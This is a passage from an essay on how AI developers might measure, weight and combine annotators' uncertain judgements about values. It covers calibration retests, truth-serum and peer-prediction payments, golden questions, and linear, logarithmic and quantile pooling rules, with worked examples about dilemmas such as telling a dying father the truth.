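where δ is how often an annotator is so undecided, even after careful thought, that her second answer is in effect a guess. This avoids penalizing people for disagreeing with an expert. But Vera's match rate of 0.7 means only that η(1 − δ) = 0.4. If δ is zero, she read just 40% of the pairs carefully. If δ is 0.6, she read all of them carefully and was torn on most.

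Liu and colleagues assume that δ is small for committed annotators, which is plausible for most everyday requests. But on the questions where developers most want to record uncertainty, the assumption could lead them to mistake doubt for laziness and withhold a bonus from the annotators who thought hardest.

### An answer after learning more

Developers could instead score people on how well they predict what they will conclude after reflection, but they would have to specify what that reflection involves. For example, Ruth might read a brief with the best arguments on each side, talk to two hospice nurses and wait a week. Before starting, she would state the probability that she will choose A at the end.

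This measures how well she foresees how information and argument will affect her, which seems closer to insight than predicting an answer she gives under the same conditions. It also allows a check that does not need a true answer. Suppose Ruth now gives A a probability of 0.55, and thinks the nurses are equally likely to move her to 0.8 or to 0.3. The average is 0.55, so her current probability already accounts for both possibilities. If she instead thought they were equally likely to move her to 0.9 or to 0.6, the average would be 0.75, and she should say 0.75 today instead of waiting for a change she already expects. Developers could look for such predictable shifts across many people and questions.

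The check works only if Ruth's probability is a belief, either about which reply is right or about what she would conclude. If the nurses' stories change what she cares about, a shift doesn't necessarily mean she was mistaken before.

Ruth could game this reference answer by refusing to be persuaded, and the organisers could influence it by choosing which arguments she reads. The organisers could test how much the choice of arguments matters by randomly giving each person one of two briefs that both sides accept as fair. If people's conclusions differ greatly between the briefs, they have been forecasting what they would conclude after reading one particular document, not "what I would conclude on reflection".

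Walter does well again because he knows that no nurse will change his mind. Someone who always agrees with the last person to speak also does well, provided she knows who that will be.

### A choice with real consequences

People's actions might reveal their values better than their answers do. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, had people vote on whether everyone in their group should donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical, so the hypothetical votes would have been a very poor forecast of the binding ones.

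A score based on real choices would measure how well people predict their own behaviour when something is at stake. That behaviour depends on money, habit and willpower as well as values. Alice, who could not decide between a meal out and bed nets, might say there is a 95% chance she will buy the meal, and then buy it. She would get an excellent score and still have no idea how much she owes to distant strangers. She could also manipulate the score by choosing whatever she had predicted, which is tempting when the choice costs little and the bonus is large.

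Most annotation questions are about choices that annotators will never face in real life. Few annotators will have to decide in the next month what to tell a dying parent, for example, and developers cannot arrange that situation.

### Other people's answers

The last candidate to stand in for a true answer is what other people say. The simplest version pays people when their answers match. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 such schemes, traces this one to a computer game in which two players labelled the same image and scored when their labels agreed. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type just "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. For questions about values, this scheme would pay people to report what they think the majority believes instead of their own opinion.

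*Peer prediction* tries to remove that incentive by taking into account how common each answer is likely to be. Suppose a journal accepts 20% of papers. If a reviewer likes a paper, the chance that another reviewer likes it must be above 20%, and if she dislikes it, the chance must be below 20%. The organiser converts her verdict into a probability that the other reviewer likes the paper, then scores that probability against the other reviewer's verdict. This requires the organiser to know the 20% and how reviewers' own opinions change their estimates of what others think, which Lehmann considers unlikely in most real applications.

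The *Bayesian truth serum* does without that knowledge by asking each person two questions: what is your answer, and what percentage of people will give each answer? Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed paying more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Each answer's score is

ln(actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

where the geometric mean comes from averaging the logarithms of the predictions. The full version also scores the predictions themselves.

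Suppose 70% of annotators favour telling the father and 30% favour silence. Those who favour telling predict that 15% will choose silence, while those who favour silence predict 40%. The geometric mean of the predictions for silence is 0.15^0.7 × 0.40^0.3 ≈ 0.20, so its score is ln(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.40. The geometric mean for telling is 0.85^0.7 × 0.60^0.3 ≈ 0.77, so its score is ln(0.70/0.77) ≈ −0.09. Silence scores higher because more annotators chose it than the group predicted.

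Weaver and Prelec use the question "Have you ever exaggerated the deductions on your income tax return?" to explain why this should reward honesty. People who have done so tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who have not. They should therefore expect the group's average prediction of the share answering "yes" to be too low, which makes "yes" their best answer. The same reasoning favours "no" for people who have never done it.

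The reasoning requires a large group in which everyone starts from the same beliefs about the population, updates them in the same way, and can count on the others to be honest. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions, and Lehmann notes that people's starting beliefs often differ a lot. Some dishonest strategies are also rewarded at least as well as honesty if everyone follows them.

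### Do these payments make people honest?

In the vote on the arts donation, Weaver and Prelec promised a third group extra money based on its truth-serum scores. Only 47% of this group voted for the hypothetical donation, close to the 44% in the binding vote. In a similar experiment that Lehmann describes, support was 40% in real votes and 81% in hypothetical ones, and the truth serum lowered hypothetical support only to 66%.

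The formula may not be what causes the improvement. In most of these studies, the researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining how. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that it works whether or not anyone calculates a score. He finds that it improves accuracy slightly but robustly. Weaver and Prelec have some evidence that the formula itself has an effect. In their survey, which asked people which names they recognised, 27 participants saw their payments but received no explanation. These participants claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on.

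Payments can also make people's answers less truthful. In the first experimental test of peer prediction, people played a simple version repeatedly, saw what each combination of answers paid, and soon coordinated on dishonest answers that paid more. A group paid a flat fee answered more truthfully. As Lehmann points out, the game was unusually easy to exploit, and honesty took no effort. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested a leading scoring rule for beliefs and found that when people had information about its incentives, their answers moved further from the truth, towards the middle of the scale. An annotator who understood such a rule might therefore look less sure than she was.

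Newer schemes address some of these weaknesses. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed one for comparisons like those in RLHF. Each person judges a single pair and receives a bonus or penalty that depends on other people's comparisons. If everyone uses the same strategy, honesty earns them the most. The proof assumes that if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B or B to C. Contested values could violate this assumption. If a third of people rank the options A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

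Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the usual proofs assume people value each extra point equally. This assumption fails when only high scores earn a bonus, as in one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, where the top third received $25. No existing scheme naturally gives a stronger guarantee, although they constructed one that does for questions with two possible answers. Lehmann concludes that nobody should recommend these mechanisms for practical use yet.

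### Honesty is not insight

Even a perfect truth serum would only get people to report what they think. Developers could use it with options such as "settled", "leaning" and "torn", and it might discourage annotators from ticking "settled" just to look competent. But Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that some biases may be unconscious and resist even large rewards. If Walter sincerely believes he has examined his commitment to honesty, paying him to be truthful will not change his answer.

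The predictions measure something different again, which is how well a person knows other people's views. A pollster could predict everyone else's views on privacy almost perfectly without ever having thought about her own, while a hermit who knows his own views could be very bad at predicting other people's.

Researchers now also use peer prediction on AI models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a model's answer earns a higher score the more it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. This scoring makes sense if all the answers reflect the same facts, since an honest answer then contains clues to the others. But an annotator with unusual values may answer honestly and still provide few clues to anyone else's answers.

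Calibration applies much better when the question is explicitly about other people. A good poll can estimate the answer to "What share of people in this country would find this joke offensive?", so developers could use Cooke's method on it almost unchanged. French would object to letting the best predictors replace the public, but the objection is weaker if developers poll the public on some questions and use predictions only for the many thousands they cannot afford to ask about.

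### Golden questions

Annotation companies already mix *golden questions*, whose answers they know, into annotators' work and check who gets them right. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied how to choose such questions for preference data and how to base bonuses on them.

One group of researchers recommends including questions that have a nearly certain answer but look like all the others. To find them, they ran a reward model over pairs of replies and picked the pairs where the predicted probability that a person would prefer one reply was furthest from 0.5. On most of the six datasets, the model's predictions matched human choices for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

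They then tested 90 annotators recruited online. Some golden questions were ordinary-looking pairs chosen in this way, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got every golden question right were more accurate on the remaining pairs than those who missed at least one, and the gap was larger with the ordinary-looking questions. Accuracy in preference data can only mean agreement with existing labels, so this is good evidence that golden questions identify people who read carefully and share common judgements.

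Their theory also shows why checking effort is harder than it seems. If annotators' effort stayed fixed, a longer test would quickly make the bonus almost certain for anyone above the pass mark. But annotators who know this can relax until they are just above the mark, which keeps the result uncertain. The variance in who passes falls only in proportion to 1/√(n ln n), where n is the number of golden questions, so going from 100 to 400 questions cuts the variance by a factor of about 2.3.

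Golden questions do not measure how well people know their own values. Liu, Cai and colleagues reject evenly split questions because a thoughtful choice on one looks the same as a random one. This excludes the relevant cases, such as the pair about the dying father. An attentive person with a firm minority view could also fail a golden question, because a reward model's predictions are most confident where most people agree. Developers can reduce this risk by using only questions with a factual or obvious answer, such as a choice between a relevant reply and gibberish.

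### Giving some people's values more weight

If developers have some kind of calibration score for each person, the most direct way to use it is Cooke's, which gives more weight to people with better scores. Suppose 100 people judge whether the counselling service should warn the brother, and 60 favour a warning while 40 favour keeping the confidence. If those 40 get twice the weight because they predicted their own answers better, keeping the confidence wins with 80 of 140 weighted votes, or 57%.

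The two sides could easily get different scores. Someone who believes a counsellor must never break confidentiality can predict her own answer to every case, unlike someone who weighs each case separately. Weights based on retests would therefore favour people who follow simple rules. Even on questions about harm, where Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators, the choice of which annotators to count changed some verdicts.

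The case for such weights is that some answers, like Jon's coin tosses, contain less information than Ruth's judgements and should count for less. Weights based on performance also have a good record on questions of fact. Developers also weight people in other ways. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users replies from a stronger and a weaker model, and giving less weight to people who do not prefer the stronger model's reply. This may work well for spotting careless users, but someone who prefers the weaker model's gentler tone would lose influence over questions of tone, where her preference is as good as anyone's.

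Whether weighting is fair depends on why the developers asked people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may apply the developers' own judgement to more cases than the developers have time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide, because they represent the people the system affects.

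If annotators stand in for the developers, favouring those who agree with the developers is reasonable. Coyne's example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early RLHF system, whose researchers tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time and wrote openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. If annotators provide evidence about a medicine's dosage, weighting them by expertise makes sense. But if they are a sample of community opinion, weighting them by calibration distorts the sample whenever calibration scores are related to views. And if they have authority as representatives, it comes from who they are, so a high score on a retest does not entitle Walter to a second vote.

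Coyne recommends using separate processes to judge different qualities. A developer could weight annotators by their performance when they judge factual accuracy, but count them equally when they judge whether an assistant should take sides in a political dispute. Coyne also warns against presenting a system as an expression of other people's judgement when the developers kept control. Weighting a public panel by its members' scores without saying so would come close to that.

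### Correcting people's numbers

Developers could instead correct people's stated confidence and leave each person with one vote. Vera said she was 90% confident but repeated only 70% of her choices, so they could replace each of her 90s with a 70. If they split her vote by confidence, it would change from 0.9 for her choice and 0.1 for the other reply to 0.7 and 0.3. This corrects her overconfidence without punishing her for being unsure.

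Twenty repeated choices are too few to correct her precisely, because a rate of 70% based on 20 answers has a standard error of about ten percentage points. Developers could combine her record with the group's. If annotators who say 90% usually repeat 85% of their choices, developers could count that as 20 more answers with 17 repeats, which gives (14 + 17)/40, or about 78%. They would also need a separate correction for each kind of question. Weaver and Prelec cite research on hypothetical valuations in which the right correction varied with the thing being valued and the context.

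Correcting people's stated confidence is fairer than weighting people, but it can still change which option wins. Suppose the 60 people who favour a warning all say they are 90% confident and repeat 70% of their answers, while the 40 who favour confidentiality say 100% and never change. If each person's vote is split between the options according to their confidence, the share for a warning is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% before the correction and 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% after it. Everyone still has one vote, but confidentiality now has the majority. The 42% better predicts how the group would answer next month, but it is a questionable record of what they want today, since 60 of them asked for a warning.

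The correction also applies only to the statement that developers tested. If Vera said there was a 90% chance that her choice was morally right, her retest does not justify lowering that figure to 70%, because someone can reasonably be more confident that a view is right than that she will stick to it.

### Using scores only as feedback

Developers could also show people their scores without adjusting the data. They might tell Vera that she repeated 14 of the 20 choices she was 90% sure of, let her see the six she changed, and ask whether she wants to revise any of her numbers. This gives nobody extra influence, so French's objection to paternalism does not apply. Vera may also give reasons that a score cannot show, such as that she misread two replies, has changed her mind about one, and still cannot decide about the other three.

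It is less clear that feedback would help. Weaver and Prelec suggest that scores could teach people to give better information. But Lehmann describes a large experiment on reporting coin tosses and dice rolls in which feedback after every answer added little beyond telling people that honesty would pay. That experiment concerned lying about something people could see, so it is only indirect evidence about whether feedback would help people predict their own judgements.

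Feedback might also discourage people from changing their minds. If Vera sees that doing so lowers her score, she may start memorizing her answers or choosing a rule she can follow every time. She would look better calibrated and become more like Walter. Developers can reduce this pressure by not using scores to set pay, and by telling people that 70% is a good answer if they repeat about 70% of their choices.

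For contested values, the best default is feedback with equal votes, so developers should not give people more say for being predictable. They can store Vera's retest record beside her original numbers, so that anyone who later wants a forecast can correct those numbers. They can also exclude annotators who fail obvious golden questions, because carelessness is a reason to discard an answer whatever values it seems to express.

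## Combining uncertain answers from many people

Even if everyone's vote counts equally, there are several ways to combine the votes when each one is a probability. Suppose Vera puts the chance that A is the better reply at 0.9, and another annotator, Paul, puts it at 0.5. A *pooling rule* is a formula that turns several people's probability distributions into one. Researchers mostly use three pooling rules, which can give very different results.

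### Three rules

The *linear pool* averages the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where pᵢ is person i's probability and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. With equal weights, Vera and Paul pool to 0.70.

The *logarithmic pool* multiplies. For each possible outcome, it raises everyone's probability to the power of their weight and multiplies the results, then rescales so that the outcomes add up to 1:

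p(A) = c × p₁(A)^w₁ × p₂(A)^w₂ × … × pₙ(A)^wₙ

where c is the rescaling factor. For Vera and Paul, reply A gets √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671 and reply B gets √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224. Rescaled, A's share is 0.671/0.895 = 0.75.

With only two options, the logarithmic pool is the same as averaging the Bradley-Terry gaps. Vera's 0.9 is a gap of 2.20 and Paul's 0.5 is a gap of 0, so the average gap is 1.10, which gives a probability of 0.75. But a reward model trained on both probabilities as labels would predict 0.70, because the usual penalty is smallest at the average of the labels. Developers who train on everyone's raw answers are therefore using the linear pool, whether or not they intend to.

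*Quantile averaging* is for quantities, such as how likely an injury must be before the counselling service should warn the man's brother. It averages the values that people give at each quantile:

Q(r) = w₁Q₁(r) + w₂Q₂(r) + … + wₙQₙ(r)

where Qᵢ(r) is the value below which person i puts a share r of their probability. Anyone can do this in a spreadsheet by averaging the 5% points, the medians and the 95% points.

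Leila thinks the brother never agreed to bear the risk, and her 90% interval for her threshold is 0 to 1%. Omar worries that men will stop seeking help, and his interval is 10 to 11%. Quantile averaging, which averages the ends of the intervals, gives 5 to 6%, which neither of them believes. The linear pool would put about 45% of the probability on Leila's range, 45% on Omar's, and almost none on 5 to 6%. The logarithmic pool has the same problem as quantile averaging when both distributions are bell curves of equal width, because it also gives 5 to 6%.

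Cooke (2022) proves in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the spread of a quantile average does not depend on how far apart people's answers are. If Omar's range were 50 to 51%, the average would be 25 to 26%, still one percentage point wide.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, attribute the rule's behaviour to the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest number in a set. The harmonic mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is 0.02, while their ordinary average is 0.5. Quantile averaging takes the harmonic mean of the experts' densities, so they conclude that any region one expert considers unlikely tends to get little probability. Leila and Omar are a counterexample, since nearly all of the result lies where both of them put almost nothing. This can happen because the formula combines the density at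 Leila's median with the density at Omar's median, and their medians are at different thresholds.

A developer could still adopt 5.5% as a policy. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) distinguishes a consensus, which everyone takes on as their own opinion, from a compromise, which people accept only when acting for the group. Leila and Omar might accept 5.5% as a compromise, but someone would have to ask them first. Some midpoints are worse for both sides than either extreme. If half of a group wants the dying father told the truth and half wants him left in peace, hinting that the family is hiding something would satisfy neither half.

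### Properties that tell the rules apart

Statisticians and philosophers often choose between rules for combining answers by listing the properties a good rule should have. Most of these lists assume that people are judging facts.

The result of a linear pool can depend on whether people update on new information before or after their answers are combined. Suppose two doctors put the chance of an infection at 0.9 and 0.5, and then a test gives a result that is nine times as likely in a healthy patient as in an infected one. If each doctor updates first, they move to 0.5 and 0.1, and the linear pool gives 0.30. If they pool first, they get 0.70, which the test result lowers to 0.21. The logarithmic pool gives 0.25 in either order. Dietrich and List point out that when the order matters, someone can influence the result by choosing when to release information.

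This property is less useful for values, because it depends on the information meaning the same thing to everyone. Omar's point about men avoiding the service may change Ruth's mind but not Leila's. Developers can deal with the timing problem more simply by giving everyone the same brief before they answer and asking again if something important comes up.

The rules also treat zeros differently. If nine people give A a probability of 0.9 and a tenth person gives it 0, the linear pool is 0.81 but the logarithmic pool is 0. If one person says 0 and another says 1, the logarithmic pool is undefined. Replacing the 0 in the first example with a small number makes the result depend on the number chosen. The logarithmic pool is 0.82 with 0.01 and 0.74 with 0.0001.

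Zeros are likely to be common in answers about values, since some people think that certain things are simply wrong. The logarithmic pool would give a veto to anyone who types 0, whatever the question. A veto can be reasonable, for example over a proposal that would expose someone to serious harm, but developers should adopt it openly, for questions they have chosen.

For values, the most important property of a pooling rule is that its result for an option should depend only on what people think of that option. Suppose Vera and Paul both give A a probability of 0.6, on a form that also offers B and "equally good". Vera gives B 0.36 and "equally good" 0.04, and Paul does the reverse. The linear pool leaves A at 0.6. The logarithmic pool raises it to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.12 + 0.12) = 0.71, although neither of them thinks A is that likely. On a form with only A and B, the logarithmic pool would have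 given 0.6. Developers decide which options go on the form, so with a rule like this they may influence the result without noticing. Dietrich and List cite a proof that, with more than two possibilities, linear pools are the only rules that judge each option only by the probabilities people give it and also keep any distribution on which everybody agrees.

A drawback of the linear pool is that it can create correlations that nobody believes in. Suppose Vera thinks there is a 0.9 chance that bluntness is better in a reply about money, and a 0.9 chance that it is better in a reply about health, and considers the two questions unrelated. Paul also considers them unrelated but gives 0.1 to each. The linear pool gives 0.5 for each question but 0.41 for bluntness being better in both, which would be 0.25 if the questions were unrelated. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, explain that a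 group with probabilities like these could accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The correlation is accurate as a description of people's values, though, because someone who favours bluntness about money is more likely to be Vera, who also favours it about health.

Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss a doctor who is 97% confident about a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. It seems the doctor should now be more than 97% confident, but any average of the two figures is lower. Dietrich and List therefore recommend multiplying probabilities without taking roots when people have separate evidence. If two people each give a probability of 0.9, the pooled probability is then 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.99. If nine people each give 0.6, it is 0.97.

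If nine people each lean slightly towards honesty, it would usually be a mistake to conclude that the group leans strongly towards it. Someone who believes that moral questions have true answers might count each person's lean as a piece of evidence, but that evidence would overlap a great deal, because all nine have read the same two replies and may have grown up with similar ideas.

### How the rules performed on expert data

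Quantile averaging has done badly on data from studies that used Cooke's classical model. Bamber and colleagues treated the averaged distribution as one more expert and scored its statistical accuracy in 33 studies. The score fell below the usual 5% cut-off in 18 of them, and below 0.1% in nine. Cooke later extended the comparison to 49 studies, including those 33. Quantile averaging failed the 5% test in 28 and the 0.1% test in 15. The linear pool failed the 5% test in only two studies with equal weights and three with performance weights.

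Quantile averaging produced distributions about twice as informative as those from the equally weighted linear pool, with average scores of 1.03 and 0.49, but they were far more certain than was justified. The comparison between these two rules is fair because neither uses the true answers. Performance weights had an advantage here because Cooke set and tested them on the same questions.

The linear pool succeeded partly because most of the experts gave ranges that were too narrow. It widens the result whenever people disagree, which makes up for some of their overconfidence. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, note that if the individual distributions are already well calibrated, a linear pool of them is too wide unless they are identical.

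Quantile averaging has defenders in other fields. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, a paper on economic forecasts, shows that it produces a distribution with the same mean as the linear pool but always a smaller variance, and argues that the distribution's shape can improve the forecast. A large project that collected COVID-19 forecasts from many research teams also adopted it. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* says that the IDEA protocol recommends it, but describes the evidence as mixed and suggests that linear pooling may do better.

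None of these tests can show which rule is best for questions about values. Howerton and colleagues faced a similar problem with projections of epidemics under policies that governments might never adopt, where there would never be an outcome to check the projections against. They advise deciding what the differences between sources mean. Quantile averaging makes sense if each source is a noisy reading of the same thing, like ten thermometers in one room. If the sources describe real alternatives, the linear pool is better because it keeps the differences. Leila and Omar really do disagree about what a counsellor owes to whom, so the linear pool suits their answers better.

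### Undecided people and divided people

The linear pool keeps more information than the alternatives, but it still loses the important distinction between uncertainty within each person and disagreement between people. Suppose 100 people each give A a probability of 0.5. In another group of 100, 50 people are certain of A and 50 are certain of B. The pooled probability of A is 0.5 for both groups.

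The variance of the pooled answer has a part within people and a part between them:

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − p)²

The total is 0.25 for both groups, but it is all within people in the undecided group and all between people in the divided group. A similar formula holds for quantities such as Leila's and Omar's thresholds, where the linear pool's variance is the average of people's own variances plus the variance of their means.

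The formula gives a rough breakdown of the variance in the kidney decision that split 53% to 47%. The total variance was 0.25. The average participant gave their usual answer 86% of the time, so the variance within people was at most about 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.12. At least half of the total therefore came from differences between people.

An assistant advising the dying man's daughter should respond differently to the two groups. If people are undecided, more thought could help. Developers could consult hospice nurses, give annotators better arguments and more time, and have the assistant take the daughter through the considerations one by one. Few people would feel overruled, whatever the assistant advised.

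If people are divided, more evidence is unlikely to settle the matter, and an assistant that always recommends telling the father imposes one side's values on the other. It would do better to find out what the daughter and her father care about, or to say that thoughtful people disagree. Developers would also have to consider fairness, because the same 50 people lose every time.

Before accepting that a group is divided, developers should check that everyone answered the same question. Bamber and colleagues say that when experts form two schools of thought with ranges that do not overlap, analysts would normally go back to the experts, because the question may have been ambiguous. Perhaps half the annotators assumed that the father had asked to be told. If the division remains after the wording is fixed, it is probably about values.

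### Keeping both layers

The simplest remedy is to store every person's answer and report the two parts of the variance next to the average. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* similarly suggests reporting separate views when values differ widely, even for scientific questions. It warns that the share of experts who hold a view may not match the chance that the view is correct.

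Another approach is to report a range. Elkin and Pettigrew describe rules under which one person's 20% and another's 40% become a group opinion of 20 to 40%. The European Food Safety Authority did this in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, its review of bisphenol A in food. Its experts had given lower and upper bounds for their probabilities. At each dose, the authority took the lowest and highest figures that any expert had given, so the range covered both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among them. It also reported the average lower bound and the average upper bound.

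An envelope ignores how many people hold each view, which is a serious drawback on contested questions. The table compares four groups of 100 people.

| Group | Average | Variance within people | Variance between people | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50 at 1 and 50 at 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 to 1 |
| 50 at 0.8 and 50 at 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
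| 98 at 0.5, one at 1 and one at 0 | 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.005 | 0 to 1 |

In the last group, just two people make the envelope as wide as it is for the evenly split group. Forecasters sometimes leave out the most extreme answers, which is called *trimming*. Howerton and colleagues describe this as a way to narrow a pool that is too spread out. Trimming answers about values would exclude the people with the rarest views, who may have thought about the question as carefully as anyone.

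The split also depends on how accurate people's numbers are. If unsure people give answers closer to the middle of a scale, as they did when pricing lotteries, some disagreement will look like indecision. Asking some of the same people again later would help show how much.

### Voting

Developers could avoid pooling probabilities by asking each person to pick an answer and counting the picks. Everyone understands a vote, and Vera's 0.9 doesn't have to mean the same as Paul's. But 100 undecided people who have to choose will split about evenly, just as the divided group does. Developers could tell the two groups apart by repeating the vote and tracking each person's picks, because only the undecided people would change sides.

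### Cooke's proposal for stakeholders

For questions of value, Cooke proposed a different method from his classical model. In *Stakeholder Preference Elicitation* (2005), he argues that analysts should not model a group's preferences as utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. Like French, he points out that a group does not behave like one rational individual. In his example, majorities prefer Beethoven to Bach, Bach to Mozart, and Mozart to Beethoven.

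He also objects to methods that give each criterion a fixed weight. A sensible person may want to close a dirty factory when pollution is high and unemployment is low, and to keep it open when the reverse is true. He also asks what observable behaviour corresponds to John preferring closure nine times as much as the alternative. John can vote for closure, but nothing he does can show that he prefers it by a factor of nine.

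In Cooke's method, analysts choose some options, such as plans for coastal defence, and a list of criteria, such as cost and expected deaths. Experts score every option on every criterion. Stakeholders see the scores and say which option they prefer in each pair. The analysts then place the options on a scale with a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. It assumes that each option's value varies across the population in a bell curve, with the same spread for every option. The distance between two options follows from the share of people who prefer one to the other:

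μᵢ − μⱼ = Φ⁻¹(share who prefer i to j)

where μᵢ is the average value of option i, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A 60% majority gives a distance of 0.25, and an 80% majority gives 0.84. Finally, the analysts use regression to see how well the experts' scores explain the positions. If the fit is good, they can predict how people would feel about a new plan without asking them again.

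This resembles how developers fit a reward model, but with a bell curve instead of the Bradley-Terry formula. Cooke adds explicit criteria and checks on whether the model fits. In his invented example, ten people compare six cars, and he concludes that the model explains their preferences poorly. Developers could run similar checks on reward models, since they may want to know whether people chose a reply because it was honest or because it was short.

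The method makes little allowance for people who are unsure. Thurstone's bell curve describes differences between people who each have definite values. In *UNIBALANCE*, the guide to his software, Cooke (2008) advises analysts to avoid "equal" answers and blanks where possible. The software also counts circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If someone makes so many that they could have been answering at random, Cooke suggests that analysts consider dropping that person. In the car example, four of the ten people would fail this test. Some people who fail will have been careless, but someone torn between cost and deaths can also make circular choices. Failing the test does not show that a person answered at random.

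The single scale also hides disagreement. Cooke says that his method has no problem with the three composers because it would give them all the same value, but it would also do so if nobody cared which one they heard. His software partly addresses this with a method called probabilistic inversion, which starts from a simulated population with random utilities and adjusts it as little as possible until the simulated majorities match the real ones. This estimates how utilities vary and correlate across the population, although many different populations could produce the same majorities.

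### Moral Graph Elicitation

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, reject both averaging and voting. They argue that values depend on context, so an average loses information about which value is useful where. They also argue that people's values improve as they learn, so an average would favour the middle of the group over those who have learned the most. In their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, people judge which values are wiser than others.

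Five hundred people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics, took part in a trial of the method. Each participant picked one of three requests to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and said what the chatbot should take into account. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they pay attention to when they make such choices, and their answers went on a "values card". Someone who began with a slogan about abortion might end up with a card about helping a person find relatives with more life experience. Of the participants, 97% completed a card.

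Next, participants read three short stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another. They answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers found the leading values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from values that many other arrows point to.

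About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought the graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as wisest. In one case, a value from a woman who had considered an abortion rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method finds expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance, which is encouraging but rests on a single example.

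The stories are the weakest part of the design. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may answer "yes" partly because the story is well told. They acknowledge that the method is susceptible to the model's biases. A useful test would give other participants a story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction. If a majority also approved of the reverse change, the arrow would be weak evidence of which value is wiser.

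The graph also may not show whether participants were undecided or divided. Klingefjord and colleagues leave out conflicts they cannot resolve, about 4% of the total, so that an AI system can use its own discretion there. An arrow could be missing because half of the participants said "yes" and half said "no", or because nearly everyone said "not sure". Publishing the counts of all three answers for every pair would be an easy improvement.

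### Should unsure people count for less?

For questions of fact, some researchers give unsure people less weight. *Deriving expert-driven seismic and wind fragility functions for non-engineered residential typologies*, a study of houses in the Philippines, had experts estimate what earthquakes and winds the houses could withstand. It weighted each estimate by the expert's confidence level raised to the power of 1.5, so an estimate with a confidence of 3 counted about five times as much as one with a confidence of 1. Colson and Cooke point out that performance weights that change from question to question have a similar effect.

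There is a reasonable case for giving less weight to unsure people's answers about values. Someone who has never thought about deathbeds may not want their answer to count as much as a hospice nurse's. If some of the unsure people have no opinion at all, their answers add noise and can decide a close vote. People who are sure may also care more about the result.

Some pooling rules already give more influence to people who are more confident. Suppose that, in a choice between A and B, 60 people give A a probability of 0.6 and 40 people give it 0.1. A wins a vote by 60 to 40, but the linear pool gives A only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40, so B comes out ahead. The logarithmic pool gives confident people even more influence. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5 combine to 0.75 in the linear pool and to 0.91 in the logarithmic one. Adding a confidence weight to either rule would count the same confidence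 twice.

The main argument against giving surer people more weight is that sureness is poor evidence of how much someone knows about their own values or how much they care. Walter, who always picks the more honest reply, is sure because he has never questioned his rule. Ruth gave A only 0.55, but she thought a wrong choice would be far worse than Tom did. People who follow a simple principle may be surer, so weights based on sureness could change which side wins, just as calibration weights could.

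Weighting answers by confidence would also encourage people to exaggerate. An annotator who learns that confident answers count five times as much has a reason to claim confidence, and then the developers lose the information they wanted. Even in the linear pool, someone at 0.6 can help A by saying 1. Taking the median of people's probabilities removes most of this temptation, because moving from 0.6 to 1 changes nothing if the median is below 0.6. But the median also ignores most of what people say about their doubts. If 51 people say 1 and 49 say 0, the median is 1.

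Elections do not give confident voters extra ballots, and people who feel they know too little can choose not to vote. Developers could offer annotators the same choice with a button such as "I would rather leave this one to others". Someone with no opinion could then abstain, while Ruth, who is torn but has thought hard about the question, would keep a full vote.

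## Training and acting on uncertain preferences

If Ruth keeps a full vote, developers still have to decide what a reward model should learn from her probability. They can use it as a *soft label*, a training label such as 0.6 for reply A and 0.4 for reply B instead of a single choice.

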